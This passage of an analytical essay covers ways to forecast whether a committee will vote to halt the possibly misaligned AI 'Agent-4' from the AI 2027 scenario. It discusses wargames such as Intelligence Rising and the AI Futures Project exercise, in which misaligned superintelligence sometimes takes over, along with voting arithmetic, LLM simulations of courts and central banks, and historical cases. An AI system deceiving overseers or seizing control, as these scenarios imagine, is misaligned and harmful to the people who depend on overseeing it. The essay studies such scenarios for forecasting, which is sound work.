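If eight casts play the vote on Agent-4 and six vote to continue, the panel shouldn't simply report a 75% chance of continuing. With only eight games, chance alone could have changed the result substantially. The players also differ from the people they represent, and more games don't correct for that. In the artists' dispute, the government gave in to the artists' demands, but the role-plays most often ended in a milder version of that decision. Another hundred games with similar players would probably have made a panel more confident in the wrong answer.

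The two errors need separate treatment. Suppose the panel put the chance of a vote to continue at 55% before the games, and judges its research to be as informative as about ten independent games. If the results of any two games correlate at 0.2 because the casts are alike and use the same briefs, the formula for the effective number of judges counts eight games as 3.3 independent ones. Averaging the panel's 55% with the 75% from the games, using weights of 10 and 3.3, gives 60%. Counting all eight games in full would have given 64%. Both the ten and the 0.2 are hard to estimate, but choosing them makes the panel state how much it trusts its players.

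Players also don't face the real consequences of their choices. A player who votes to stop Agent-4 doesn't lose power over the most important project in the world, as a real executive would, so players could be too willing to stop. They might also take risks that a real official wouldn't, because nobody dies if they continue and Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned. The panel can't assume that these errors cancel out.

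Role-play can give useful warning of an outcome even when it rates another as more likely. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley, which ended with the contract cancelled. Role-play gave a 42% chance of cancellation, and unaided judgement gave 12%. Both methods rated an agreement as more likely, so both would count as wrong if the panel scored only the most likely outcome. But a negotiator who had seen the 42% forecast would have had good reason to prepare for cancellation.

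Organisers may also reject results they don't like. When New Zealand was about to split up its state electricity generator, the power company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of the rival firms. The executives behaved so differently in the role-play from how they expected the real market to behave that the company ignored the exercise. One of its managers later told Green that events had matched the role-play, though this is one person's recollection. A panel can guard against dismissing unwelcome results by writing down, before the first game, how much each possible result would change its forecast.

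### Games about advanced AI

Nobody can score the AI exercises this way, because the events they depict haven't happened. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

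Each turn represents two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. A team can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' choices at once, using dice and scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength. If a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, it usually has to roll a die to find out whether the system is safe.

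No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is the result closest to the vote on Agent-4. It is more striking because many players already worried about AI safety and would presumably be more cautious than a typical executive.

If 40 independent games had offered the choice and none had produced a delay, that would suggest the chance of a delay is below about 7.5% per game. That figure would apply only to games of the same kind. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and had companies race ahead unless governments acted early. Teams also had victory conditions, and a player who wants to win may take a risk that a company's board would not. In the game, a team of two or three people made the choice, with no divided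 committee and no safety staff threatening to go to the newspapers.

In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. These games give some support to the view, held by the opponents of a slowdown in *AI 2027*, that a treaty is unlikely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues still found that the best outcomes depended on early trust and an agreement that the parties could verify.

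Some of the findings reflect the players as much as the real world. Teams playing the Chinese government usually took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the American government. But none of the in-person games took place in China, and the players, mostly from Europe and the United States, were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. A panel that needs to forecast China's response should find people who know its officials.

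The three facilitators helped design the game and wrote the study with a fourth colleague. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, so many of the lessons rely on memory. They describe most patterns as happening "often" or "usually" and give few counts.

The AI Futures Project's exercise is closer to the story of Agent-4. The group has run it more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people playing for four hours. It starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best programmers and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this date because it considers later events much harder to predict. Players have included staff of leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists.

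Most games end with superintelligence, which is sometimes misaligned. Cyberattacks happen in every game, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have ended in a world war. The group's summary doesn't include how often each outcome occurred, so a panel can't convert it into probabilities. A count would also combine the results of many different decisions, because a game that starts in April may never produce a committee or a vote. A panel interested in the vote should start its own game in October, with the memo already under consideration.

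Two of these sessions changed the character of one government. In one, which resembled the plan in *AI 2040*, the American leadership was far more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the cautious and competent one, everyone else behaved as the players expected, and the AIs won easily. China had less leverage to push for a pause because it had less computing power and international influence than the United States. It also had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to compromise.

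This suggests that a cautious leader matters much more in one office than in another, which is a good reason to research the president before a less powerful official. But there was only one game of each kind. If the humans had a 50% chance of winning each game, this exact pair of results would occur a quarter of the time. Kokotajlo thought that the Chinese team could have played more boldly, so a different cast might have won. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left the team little time.

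### Language models as players

Ten players are hard to find and expensive to bring back. A panel could instead give the briefs to a language model, have it play every member, and run a thousand games in a day. But the same model makes similar mistakes each time, so the extra runs would add little information. If the errors of any two runs correlate at 0.6, a thousand runs give less information than two independent ones. Using several models would help only if their errors differed.

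It is harder to check whether a model is a good stand-in than to check whether students are. Green disguised the names in his conflicts and excluded anyone who recognised the real case, but a model may have been trained on accounts of the dispute and could recognise it despite the disguise. The panel would need conflicts that ended after the model's training. It could also run the same game with people and with models and compare the full range of results. Suppose human casts vote to continue in six games out of ten, with tallies from 3–7 to 9–1, while the model votes 6–4 in nearly every game. The average tallies might match, but the model's results would understate how much the outcome depends on who is playing. The panel should also compare how often people and models propose drastic measures, such as strikes on DeepCent's data centres, since a model that proposes them too often would distort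 the debate about slowing down.

Until a model passes such tests, a panel can use it to rehearse the role-play. A few runs may show that a brief is ambiguous, that nobody has said who breaks a tie, or that members keep asking for a fact the organiser left out. These problems are easier to fix before ten people arrive.

### How many games, with whom, and who runs them

Ten games, each with a new cast, are a reasonable target. Green had at least ten role-plays of every conflict. He estimated that writing the description takes about a week. If a student's hour costs a sixth of an expert's, as he assumed, ten one-hour games with ten students each would add the cost of about 17 expert hours.

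Ten games are too few to show which way a close vote is likely to go. If the true chance of a vote to continue were 55%, ten games would usually produce three to eight such votes. Estimating that chance to within 10 percentage points would take about 95 games and 950 players. A small set of games is better for showing that an outcome is common or rare, or that the panel overlooked an option.

Role-play can also test whether a premise affects the decision, though only weakly. Suppose five casts play with DeepCent two months behind and five play with it a year behind. Four casts in the first group vote to continue, but only one in the second does. If the lag made no difference and five of the ten casts were going to continue anyway, random assignment would put at least four of those five in the first group about 10% of the time. The panel should treat such a result as a reason to run more games.

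Players don't have to be eminent. In the steel company's case, Green gave some groups a "natural leader" as chairman and people good with numbers as finance director or chief planner. Five of those eight groups chose correctly, as did five of the other nine. In the nurses' dispute, he tried two groups of real negotiators, managers and mediators. Neither group had reached agreement after an hour and a half, but both correctly named the outcome when he asked what would have happened. These samples are too small to show that experience doesn't help. A panel could use former officials for some casts, company staff for others and students for the rest. If the former officials nearly always stop and the company staff nearly always continue, that difference is the most useful result, and averaging would hide it. The panel should then go back to its profiles to see which group the real decision-makers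 resemble.

Panel members shouldn't play, because they know the forecast and may act it out. Anyone who has read *AI 2027* closely should also sit out, unless the organiser changes enough details that they can't follow either of its endings.

The facilitator needs limits too. In Intelligence Rising, facilitators decide on the spot whether a government can nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI is, so their beliefs shape the outcome. A game about one vote requires much less improvisation. The organiser can prepare answers to the questions members are likely to ask, such as whether sabotage would work, and the facilitator can refuse to improvise on the rest. Two facilitators who don't compare notes should each run half the games. If all five of one facilitator's games end in a vote to continue, and only one of the other's five does, the panel should look at how each answered questions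 before it counts any of the votes.

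## Calculating how a divided committee will vote

Once the panel has profiled the members and perhaps run role-play exercises, it can estimate how likely each member is to vote to slow down. The chance that the committee slows down can be very different from any of those estimates. The calculations below assume that the committee has ten members and needs six votes to slow down. All the figures about the Oversight Committee are illustrative.

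### From ten probabilities to one result

Suppose that every member has the same chance of voting to slow down, and that no member's vote depends on anyone else's:

| Each member's chance of voting to slow down | Six or more votes to slow down | 5–5 tie | Six or more votes to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16.6% | 20.1% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 37.7% | 24.6% | 37.7% |
| 55% | 50.4% | 23.4% | 26.2% |
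| 60% | 63.3% | 20.1% | 16.6% |

A small lean shared by all the members has a large effect on the committee's vote. If the panel gives each member a 50% chance of voting yes when the true chance is 60%, its forecast is off by 10 points for each member and by about 26 points for the committee.

Real members have different chances, so the panel adds them one at a time. It keeps a list of the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and more votes to slow down. When it adds a member whose chance is p, the new probability of k votes is

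(1 − p) × (old probability of k votes) + p × (old probability of k − 1 votes).

After a first member at 80%, the list is 20% for zero votes and 80% for one. Adding a second member at 50% changes it to 10% for zero, 50% for one and 40% for two. Adding a third at 20% changes it to 8% for zero, 42% for one, 42% for two and 8% for three. A spreadsheet can do this for ten members in ten rows.

The same method shows how much replacing one member changes the odds. Suppose nine members each have a 50% chance of voting to slow down, and the tenth, an official, has a 20% chance. The committee then has a 30% chance of choosing to slow down. If the president replaces that official with one who has an 80% chance of voting to slow down, the committee's chance rises to 45%. If two of the ten members are officials at 20% and the president replaces both with officials at 80%, the committee's chance rises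 from 23% to 53%.

### Pivotal members and ties

A member is pivotal when, given how the others vote, this member's vote changes the result. Under the six-vote rule, that happens when exactly five of the other nine vote to slow down. If each of those nine has a 50% chance of doing so, the probability is 126/512, or 24.6%. Multiplying this by the change in the tenth member's chance of voting to slow down gives the change in the committee's chance. If the tenth member goes from 20% to 80%, the committee's chance rises by about 15 points (60 × 0.246), from 30% to 45%.

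The Banzhaf index measures how much power a voting rule gives each member. To calculate it, the panel lists every way the members could vote and counts, for each member, the combinations in which changing that member's vote alone would change the result. A member's index is their count divided by the sum of all members' counts. If ten members have equal votes, each has an index of 10%.

If the chair has an ordinary vote and a casting vote to break ties, the chair is pivotal in 252 of the 512 ways the other nine members can vote, while each other member is pivotal in 112. The chair's index is then 20% and everyone else's is 8.9%.

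The tie rule that Kokotajlo and colleagues leave out matters a good deal. If every member is at 50%, a 5–5 tie has a 24.6% chance, while each of the two published tallies has only a 20.5% chance. The missing rule therefore applies to the most likely single result. Here is what ten undecided members would do under various rules:

| Rule | Chance of slowing down |
|---|---|
| Slowing down needs seven votes | 17.2% |
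| It needs six votes, and one member is absent | 25.4% |
| It needs six votes, and everyone attends | 37.7% |
| The chair breaks ties | 50.0% |
| It needs a majority of those present, and one member is absent | 50.0% |
| Continuing needs six votes, and otherwise Agent-4 is shelved | 62.3% |

Nobody's opinion differs between the rows. An hour spent finding the committee's founding document could improve the forecast more than another week of interviews.

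The Banzhaf index counts every combination of votes equally, so it reflects the voting rules but not what members want. To decide which members to research, a panel needs its own estimate of how likely each one is to vote yes. Suppose it puts four members at 90%, four at 10% and two at 50%. The measure used earlier to compare branches also applies to individual votes, where it is 2p(1 − p) multiplied by the chance that the member is pivotal, with p the member's probability of voting yes. Learning how one of the two undecided members will vote would change the forecast by 18 points on average, compared with only 5 to 7 points for one of the committed members, mainly because the panel already knows roughly what the committed members will do.

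### Why votes are seldom as close as the arithmetic suggests

So far, each member has voted independently, which is unrealistic because all ten would read the same memo, hear the same briefing about DeepCent and see the same headlines. If one more test made Agent-4 look guilty, most of them would become more willing to stop it.

Suppose that a test is due before the vote and could go either way with equal chance. If it goes badly for Agent-4, every member's chance of voting to slow down is 80%. If it goes well, it is 30%. Each member still has a 55% chance overall, but the likely tallies are very different from those of independent members at 55%:

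| Votes to slow down | Independent, 55% each | Everyone at 80% or everyone at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 10% | 34% |
| 7 | 17% | 11% |
| 6 | 24% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 6% |
| 4 | 16% | 10% |
| 0 to 3 | 10% | 33% |

The chance of an exact 6–4 vote for slowing down falls from 24% when members vote independently to 6% when they share evidence. Shared evidence pushes members in the same direction, so lopsided results become common and close ones become rare. The chance of six or more votes to slow down hardly changes, at about 50% with independent votes and 51% with shared evidence. In this example, a panel that wrongly assumed independence would estimate the winner's chances about correctly but badly misjudge the margin.

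Correlation also lowers the chance that a given member will cast the deciding vote, from 26% to 7%. Replacing a member who has a 20% chance of voting to slow down with one who has an 80% chance therefore adds about 4 points to the committee's chance of slowing down, instead of 16. The test result matters far more, since it moves the committee's chance from 5% to 97%. A panel in this position should spend its next week finding out what the test is likely to show.

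The panel's own mistakes have a similar effect. If the panel misjudges how much a test anomaly alarms non-specialists, its estimates for most members will be wrong in the same direction. To allow for this, it can estimate each member's chance of voting yes twice, once assuming the committee finds the evidence alarming and once assuming it doesn't. It then calculates the committee's chance of voting yes in each case and averages the two, weighted by how likely each case is.

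Votes on the US Supreme Court are strongly correlated. Its nine justices decided 42% of cases unanimously in the 2024–25 term, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. If they voted independently, with the same chances in every case, each would need about a 91% chance of joining the same side to produce that many unanimous decisions. *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on using language models to resolve disputes, describes an earlier study by Guimera and Sales-Pardo that predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes and the court's past voting patterns. The predictions were right 83% of the time without using the content of the case. This shows how much the other eight votes reveal about the ninth, although a forecaster wouldn't know those votes in advance.

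Factions can have the opposite effect. With four members at 90%, four at 10% and two at 50%, the chance of a tie is 36%, compared with 25% when all ten are at 50%. If OpenBrain's leaders and the officials opposed each other, close votes would be common. Committees may also hold votes only on questions that divide them. On the other hand, members who expect to lose sometimes join the majority for appearances' sake. So the panel should ask whether the evidence would move the two groups together or drive them apart before it decides how surprising a 6–4 vote would be.

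### Motions, agendas and members who follow the chair

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) point out in their European Central Bank (ECB) conference slides for *FOMC In Silico* that traditional models of central banks usually leave out agenda setting, persuasion and dissent. The arithmetic above leaves them out too, although each can reverse a result.

A compromise can change the result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose four members want to stop using Agent-4 and four want to continue at full speed. The other two want extra monitoring, but would rather stop than continue at full speed. In a vote between stopping and continuing at full speed, the committee votes 6–4 to stop. If the chief executive instead offers extra monitoring as the alternative to stopping, those two and the four who favour full speed all prefer it, so the committee votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4. The same ten people can therefore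 produce both of the tallies in *AI 2027*, depending on the motion. A panel should ask for each member's full ranking of the options, because a yes or no on slowing down wouldn't show how they would vote on a compromise.

The order of the votes can also decide the outcome. For example, the members might rank the options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stop | Compromise | Full speed |
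| 3 | Compromise | Full speed | Stop |
| 3 | Full speed | Stop | Compromise |

The last group thinks the compromise gives up time without settling whether Agent-4 is safe. Stopping beats the compromise by 7–3, the compromise beats full speed by 7–3, and full speed beats stopping by 6–4. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants full speed would first hold a vote between stopping and the compromise.

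This works only if the other members don't anticipate it. The four who most want to stop could realize that stopping will lose the second vote, and back the compromise in the first vote to at least avoid full speed. To forecast whether they will, the panel has to know who sets the agenda and which members count votes in advance.

Members who follow the chair have an even greater effect. If the chief executive chairs the committee and votes to continue, and the other nine members are at 50%, slowing down has a 25% chance. If three of those nine always copy him, all six remaining members must vote to slow down, and the chance falls below 2%. If he and the three who copy him voted to slow down instead, the chance would be 89%. His colleagues' profiles can therefore matter as much as his own. Comparing the two votes in a role-play exercise shows how many players move towards the chair.

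### Forecasting the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court is a good place to test vote forecasts because it decides dozens of cases a year and publishes how each justice voted. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) describes the Supreme Court Forecasting Project, which compared a statistical model's forecasts with those of legal experts. For each case in the term that began in October 2002, the model and the experts predicted, before oral argument, whether the court would affirm or reverse the lower court's ruling.

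The researchers built the model from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. It used six facts about each case, including its subject, which court it came from, who was suing, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. From these, the researchers made a decision tree for each justice, a series of questions that ends in a predicted vote. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree for divided cases predicted that she would vote to reverse any liberal ruling. It therefore predicted the same vote in two cases about race in university admissions, and was right about the one involving undergraduates but wrong about the one involving a law school.

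The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. They forecast cases in their own fields, could use any information they liked, and didn't discuss their forecasts with other experts assigned the same case.

| | Statistical model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes correct | 75.0% | 59.1% |
| Individual votes correct | 66.7% | 67.9% |

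The difference in outcomes was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the difference in votes was not. The experts did worst on O'Connor, who was often the pivotal justice, and the model did considerably better on her. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004), a longer account of the same contest, shows that the experts had difficulty with the justices in the centre and were best at predicting the most ideological ones, whose votes were least likely to change the result.

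A panel that tests itself on real committees should score its predictions of the result as well as of the individual votes. In a 5–4 case, a forecast can get eight of the nine votes right and still name the wrong winner, while a forecast of 9–0 can get four votes wrong and name the right one. Feldman (2026) draws the same distinction between votes and results in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*

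Some of the experts' disadvantage came from scoring each of them separately. When Martin and colleagues scored the experts' majority view on each case instead, it was right in 58.8% of cases, wrong in 30.9% and evenly split in the rest. If a third expert had broken those ties and been right as often as the experts usually were, the majority would have been right in 64.7% of cases, and the model's lead would no longer have been statistically significant.

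Always predicting a win for the side asking the court to overturn a ruling would usually beat the experts' 59.1%. The court usually takes a case in order to correct something, and Feldman reports that this side has historically won at least 66% of the time. The model's 75% is less impressive by the same comparison. So is the record of a later algorithm, which correctly predicted 70.2% of the court's decisions between 1816 and 2015, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. Justice Sotomayor said in April 2026 that such predictions show the justices are "way too predictable".

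The experts did better than the model in technical disputes about court procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, three experts correctly predicted that the court would affirm by 9–0, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal. The Oversight Committee's vote also depends on particular evidence that a list of six simple facts would leave out. The court model was built from 628 earlier decisions, and the committee has no comparable record, so a panel has to rely on judgement. The contest suggests that the panel should concentrate on judging how the members in the middle will vote.

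### Language models as court forecasters

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, July 2026) evaluated four language models on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all released in 2025 and since succeeded by stronger ones. They predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual votes came from knowing which justices are conservative and which are liberal, and little from analysing the case.

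The models also predicted too many decisions split along ideological lines, especially in politically prominent cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds. The Next Big Idea Club piece describes the same error on a smaller scale. A popular AI model, given the written arguments from each case of the 2024–25 term, predicted unanimity in 21% of cases, half the true figure, and a 6–3 split in 42%.

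A panel could easily overestimate how often the Oversight Committee's factions will oppose each other. News coverage concentrates on conflict, so people and models that learn about a committee from the news will expect more division than there is. The panel can check its estimate by looking at how often a comparable board or cabinet has split narrowly, and on what sort of question.

Watching the members deliberate doesn't always help either. In *Chatrie v. United States*, one of Feldman's examples, the police had used a warrant to get location data on the phones in an area. After the oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants. The court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search, a win for him on the main point. Members may test the side they favour with hard questions, so a committee member who cross-examines the safety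 team may still vote with it.

### Language models as central bankers

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets American interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year. Like the Oversight Committee, it has a powerful chair and members who see the same data. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) criticizes many forecasters for treating the FOMC as a single decision-maker. Several research groups have tried to do better by having a language model play each member.

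Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built simulated versions of 17 of the 19 people who take part in its meetings. Each consisted of a small language model, a biography, and a database of that person's speeches, testimony and remarks. Before every meeting, the researchers gave the simulated members the current economic figures and asked them 30 questions about policy. They measured whether the answers sounded more like a case for raising rates or for cutting them, averaged the scores, and used the average to predict a rise, a cut or no change. The results cover 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025:

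| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 47% |
| Ask each simulated member to vote | 53% |
| Score the chair's answers only | 69% |
| Score all the members' answers | 69% |
| Score the voting members' answers | 72% |
| Repeat the last meeting's decision | 78% |

Modelling every member worked no better than modelling the chair alone, and modelling only the voting members predicted just one more meeting correctly. This could mean that the others follow the chair, or that the chair speaks for a consensus they helped form. Helm and Dassori note that FOMC members rarely dissent formally, so the committee provides little evidence about close votes. Asking the simulated members to vote was also much less accurate than scoring what they said, so a panel that has a language model cast ten votes on Agent-4 may lose accuracy in the same way.

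The simplest method, repeating the last decision, did best, but it can't predict a change of course and missed all seven in this period. The simulated members caught two of the seven, although their index never predicted a cut. The Oversight Committee has no earlier decision on Agent-4 to repeat, so a panel needs a method that works at turning points, and catching two of seven is weak evidence that simulating the members does.

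The model's training data may also have included some of the outcomes. It ran to late 2023, and at meetings after that date the index did no better than always predicting no change. Accuracy rose from 69% to 75% when the simulated members could use transcripts that the FOMC had not yet released at the time. A panel that tests its method on past votes has to remove any information that was not yet public at the time of each vote.

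Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *FedSight AI*. Their system has three simulated members, each representing a type of official, who debate three options and vote. At the 16 meetings of 2023 and 2024, the best version always got the direction right and was wrong about the size of the change only once. Repeating the last decision would have got the direction right at 12 of them. The simulated members could also see the probabilities implied by financial markets two days before each meeting, so they may have been passing on the market's forecast. The simulated members don't represent real people, so Hou and colleagues could compare their votes only with the committee's decision, and the results can't show whether the system would identify who dissents.

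The largest test, in the July 2026 version of *FOMC In Silico*, covers 218 meetings since 2000. Kazinnik and Sinclair report that their simulation correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change in 91% of them. Accuracy was similar before and after the end of the model's training data, which is better evidence than Helm and Dassori's on this point. However, the FOMC left rates unchanged at meeting after meeting in some of those years, so predicting a repeat of the last decision would also score well. Accuracy at meetings where the committee changed course is therefore more useful to a panel.

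An earlier draft tested whether discussion changes the result. Kazinnik and Sinclair gave each simulated member a starting belief about the right interest rate. In one version, language models debated and voted, while in the other, a statistical voting model used the same beliefs without discussion. Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, calls the difference between the two results the "deliberation wedge". For the July 2025 meeting, the average rate was 4.42% with discussion and 4.38% without it, a difference of about a sixth of the FOMC's usual quarter-point step.

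Kazinnik and Sinclair then added political pressure to the simulation. More members dissented, but the average rate in the version with discussion fell only from 4.42% to 4.38%. An interest rate can move by a few hundredths of a point, whereas the Oversight Committee has to choose between using Agent-4 and stopping, so a shift too small to matter to the FOMC could turn a 5–5 tie on the Committee into a 6–4 vote.

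None of these results shows whether detailed profiles improve a vote forecast, but a panel can test this by adapting the design in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026). In that study, a language model predicts a Supreme Court justice's answer to a legal question, first from the facts of the case alone and then with a profile of the justice added. The profile scores 14 tendencies using only opinions from before the decision. A panel could run a similar test on a dozen past votes by company boards or government committees, giving half its members profiles of the voters and the other half only the voters' job titles. If the two halves are equally accurate, the panel can skip most of the interviews.

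## Does the vote settle the matter? Three recorded cases

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does what the majority of the Oversight Committee decides, and each ending follows from that decision. Real committees have less control over what happens next. They can fail to decide and leave the choice to somebody else, or decide and then find that the people who have to carry out the decision refuse. A panel therefore has to estimate both the vote and whether the result will hold. A vote count did not settle the matter for the Japanese leadership in 1945, the officers of a Soviet submarine in 1962 or OpenAI's board in 2023.

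### Japan, August 1945

The six members of Japan's Supreme War Council, known as the Big Six, met on 9 August 1945 to discuss the Allies' demand for surrender. The United States had bombed Hiroshima three days earlier, and the Soviet Union had attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria hours before the meeting. All six would accept peace on some terms. Prime Minister Suzuki, Foreign Minister Togo and Navy Minister Yonai wanted one condition, that the Emperor keep his throne. Army Minister Anami and the two chiefs of staff, Umezu for the army and Toyoda for the navy, wanted three more. The National WWII Museum lists these as Japan disarming its own forces, conducting any war crimes trials of its own people, and avoiding occupation.

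The members' jobs were a poor guide to their positions. According to American Heritage, Togo was the only civilian, and the other five were current or former admirals and generals. A forecaster who expected the military men to agree would have wrongly predicted a 5–1 split. Expecting the navy men to agree would also have been a mistake, because Yonai and Toyoda disagreed.

The council could act only unanimously, so changing one member's mind would not have been enough. This rule also favoured the members who demanded the most, because the three who wanted one condition could accept four, while the other three would not accept just one. Suzuki told Kido, the Emperor's key adviser, that the council had agreed on four conditions. The National WWII Museum presumes he said this because four was the fewest that all six could agree on.

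Nobody on the council had a casting vote. That night Suzuki asked Emperor Hirohito to choose, and he chose the offer with one condition. A forecaster who relied on precedent would probably have missed this, because Hirohito customarily deferred to the military, according to American Heritage.

The argument continued after his choice. The Allies replied that the Japanese people would freely decide their form of government, which put the throne's future in doubt again. On 14 August both chiefs of staff argued for fighting on, and the Emperor overruled them. According to ibiblio's *Japan Surrenders*, the cabinet then agreed to surrender at his urging.

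Some officers still rejected the decision. That night they killed the commander of the Imperial Guards division, used forged orders to occupy the palace, and searched for the recording of the Emperor's surrender speech. Anami declined to join them, although he had opposed the terms, and loyal commanders put down the revolt by morning. The National Museum of the Pacific War's *Jewel Voice* lists coups and assassination attempts among the dangers that could have prolonged the war even after the atomic bombs and the Soviet invasion. The surrender therefore depended on generals obeying a decision they had argued against.

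The evidence for the split is good. Several participants left diaries, memoirs or testimony, and Burr (2005) published a large collection of primary sources in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. The Emperor's reasons are less certain. *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* disputes the argument of two historians, Asada and Frank, that the Hiroshima bomb was decisive. Two of the historians' three main pieces of evidence are remarks that the Emperor reportedly made on 7 and 8 August, and one of those depends on Kido's testimony. A panel that wants to know what would move a tie-breaker may also have to rely on a few people who were in the room and have reasons to remember it a certain way.

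### The submarine B-59, October 1962

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy was hunting a Soviet submarine called B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Navy dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, and the submarine's crew couldn't easily tell these from real ones. The submarine's batteries were almost flat, the temperature in its compartments had reached 45–50°C, and men were fainting.

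In the popular story, three officers then voted on whether to fire the torpedo. As National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* tells it, Captain Valentin Savitsky needed the consent of all three senior officers. He gave the order and one officer agreed, but Vasili Arkhipov refused. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog about nuclear weapons, called this the most important vote in the history of the nuclear age.

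The men who described the incident afterwards told it differently:

| Witness | Where he was | His account |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of radio interception | On B-59, below | Under water, Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready. He then consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. |
| Anatoly Leonenko, torpedo officer, and Viktor Mikhailov, navigator | On B-59, below | Savitsky gave the order under water and changed his mind. Leonenko adds that he gave it again on the surface, after an American plane fired tracer bullets nearby. |
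| Ryurik Ketov | Commanding another submarine | On the surface, Savitsky called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer was blocking the hatch, and Arkhipov calmed Savitsky down. |
| Vasili Arkhipov | With Savitsky on the conning tower | Lights and gunfire blinded and shocked Savitsky, who could have ordered a dive without thinking. Arkhipov doesn't mention his own part. |

None of these accounts includes a vote. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, the captain loses his temper, talks to two colleagues and makes the decision himself. If Arkhipov persuaded him, he did so by giving advice, not by casting a veto.

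The decision rule itself is unclear. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the historian Svetlana Savranskaya said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order. The National Security Archive (2012) also reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull, which suggests that they had some discretion. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) recounts that on another submarine, B-130, a security officer told the captain that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. Arkhipov could have blocked a launch under the first rule but may have had no formal say under the others. Savitsky would still have had good reason to listen to him, since he was the brigade's chief of staff.

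The best-placed witnesses were the least helpful. Savitsky died before the story became public. Arkhipov gave his only known public account in 1997, when he was angry about a newspaper article based on Orlov's memories. According to the National Security Archive (2022), he used the word "nuclear" only to refer to the article's headline. The report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 left out the incident. None of the other witnesses saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the conning tower.

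The historian Serhii Plokhy combines the accounts in his book *Nuclear Folly*. In his version, Arkhipov restrained Savitsky under water, but the captain was ready to fire again soon after surfacing. An American destroyer then signalled an apology for the plane's behaviour, and Arkhipov saw it in time. Summaries of the book differ on how far Savitsky got. According to The American Scholar's review, the signals officer was stuck in the hatch and kept him from going below. According to Peace News, Savitsky had already reached the control room and ordered the torpedo prepared.

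Burr and Blanton reported in 2002 that the other submarine commanders didn't believe Savitsky would have given such an order. But Ketov, one of those commanders, told Savranskaya in 2012 that Savitsky had called for the torpedo and that the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

The accounts make it likely that Savitsky came close to preparing a nuclear attack and that Arkhipov helped to stop him. They don't support the story that one vote out of three prevented a war. If Plokhy is right, the first decision not to fire lasted only until the next shock, and the second depended on a jammed hatch and a signal lamp. Even a perfect forecast of the three officers' votes would have missed how briefly the first decision held and what the second depended on.

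### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the independent directors removed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and Brockman from the board.

Four is the smallest majority of six, so the board's membership mattered a great deal. If any one of the four had sided with Altman and Brockman, the vote would have split 3–3 and Altman would have stayed. In October 2025 testimony, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

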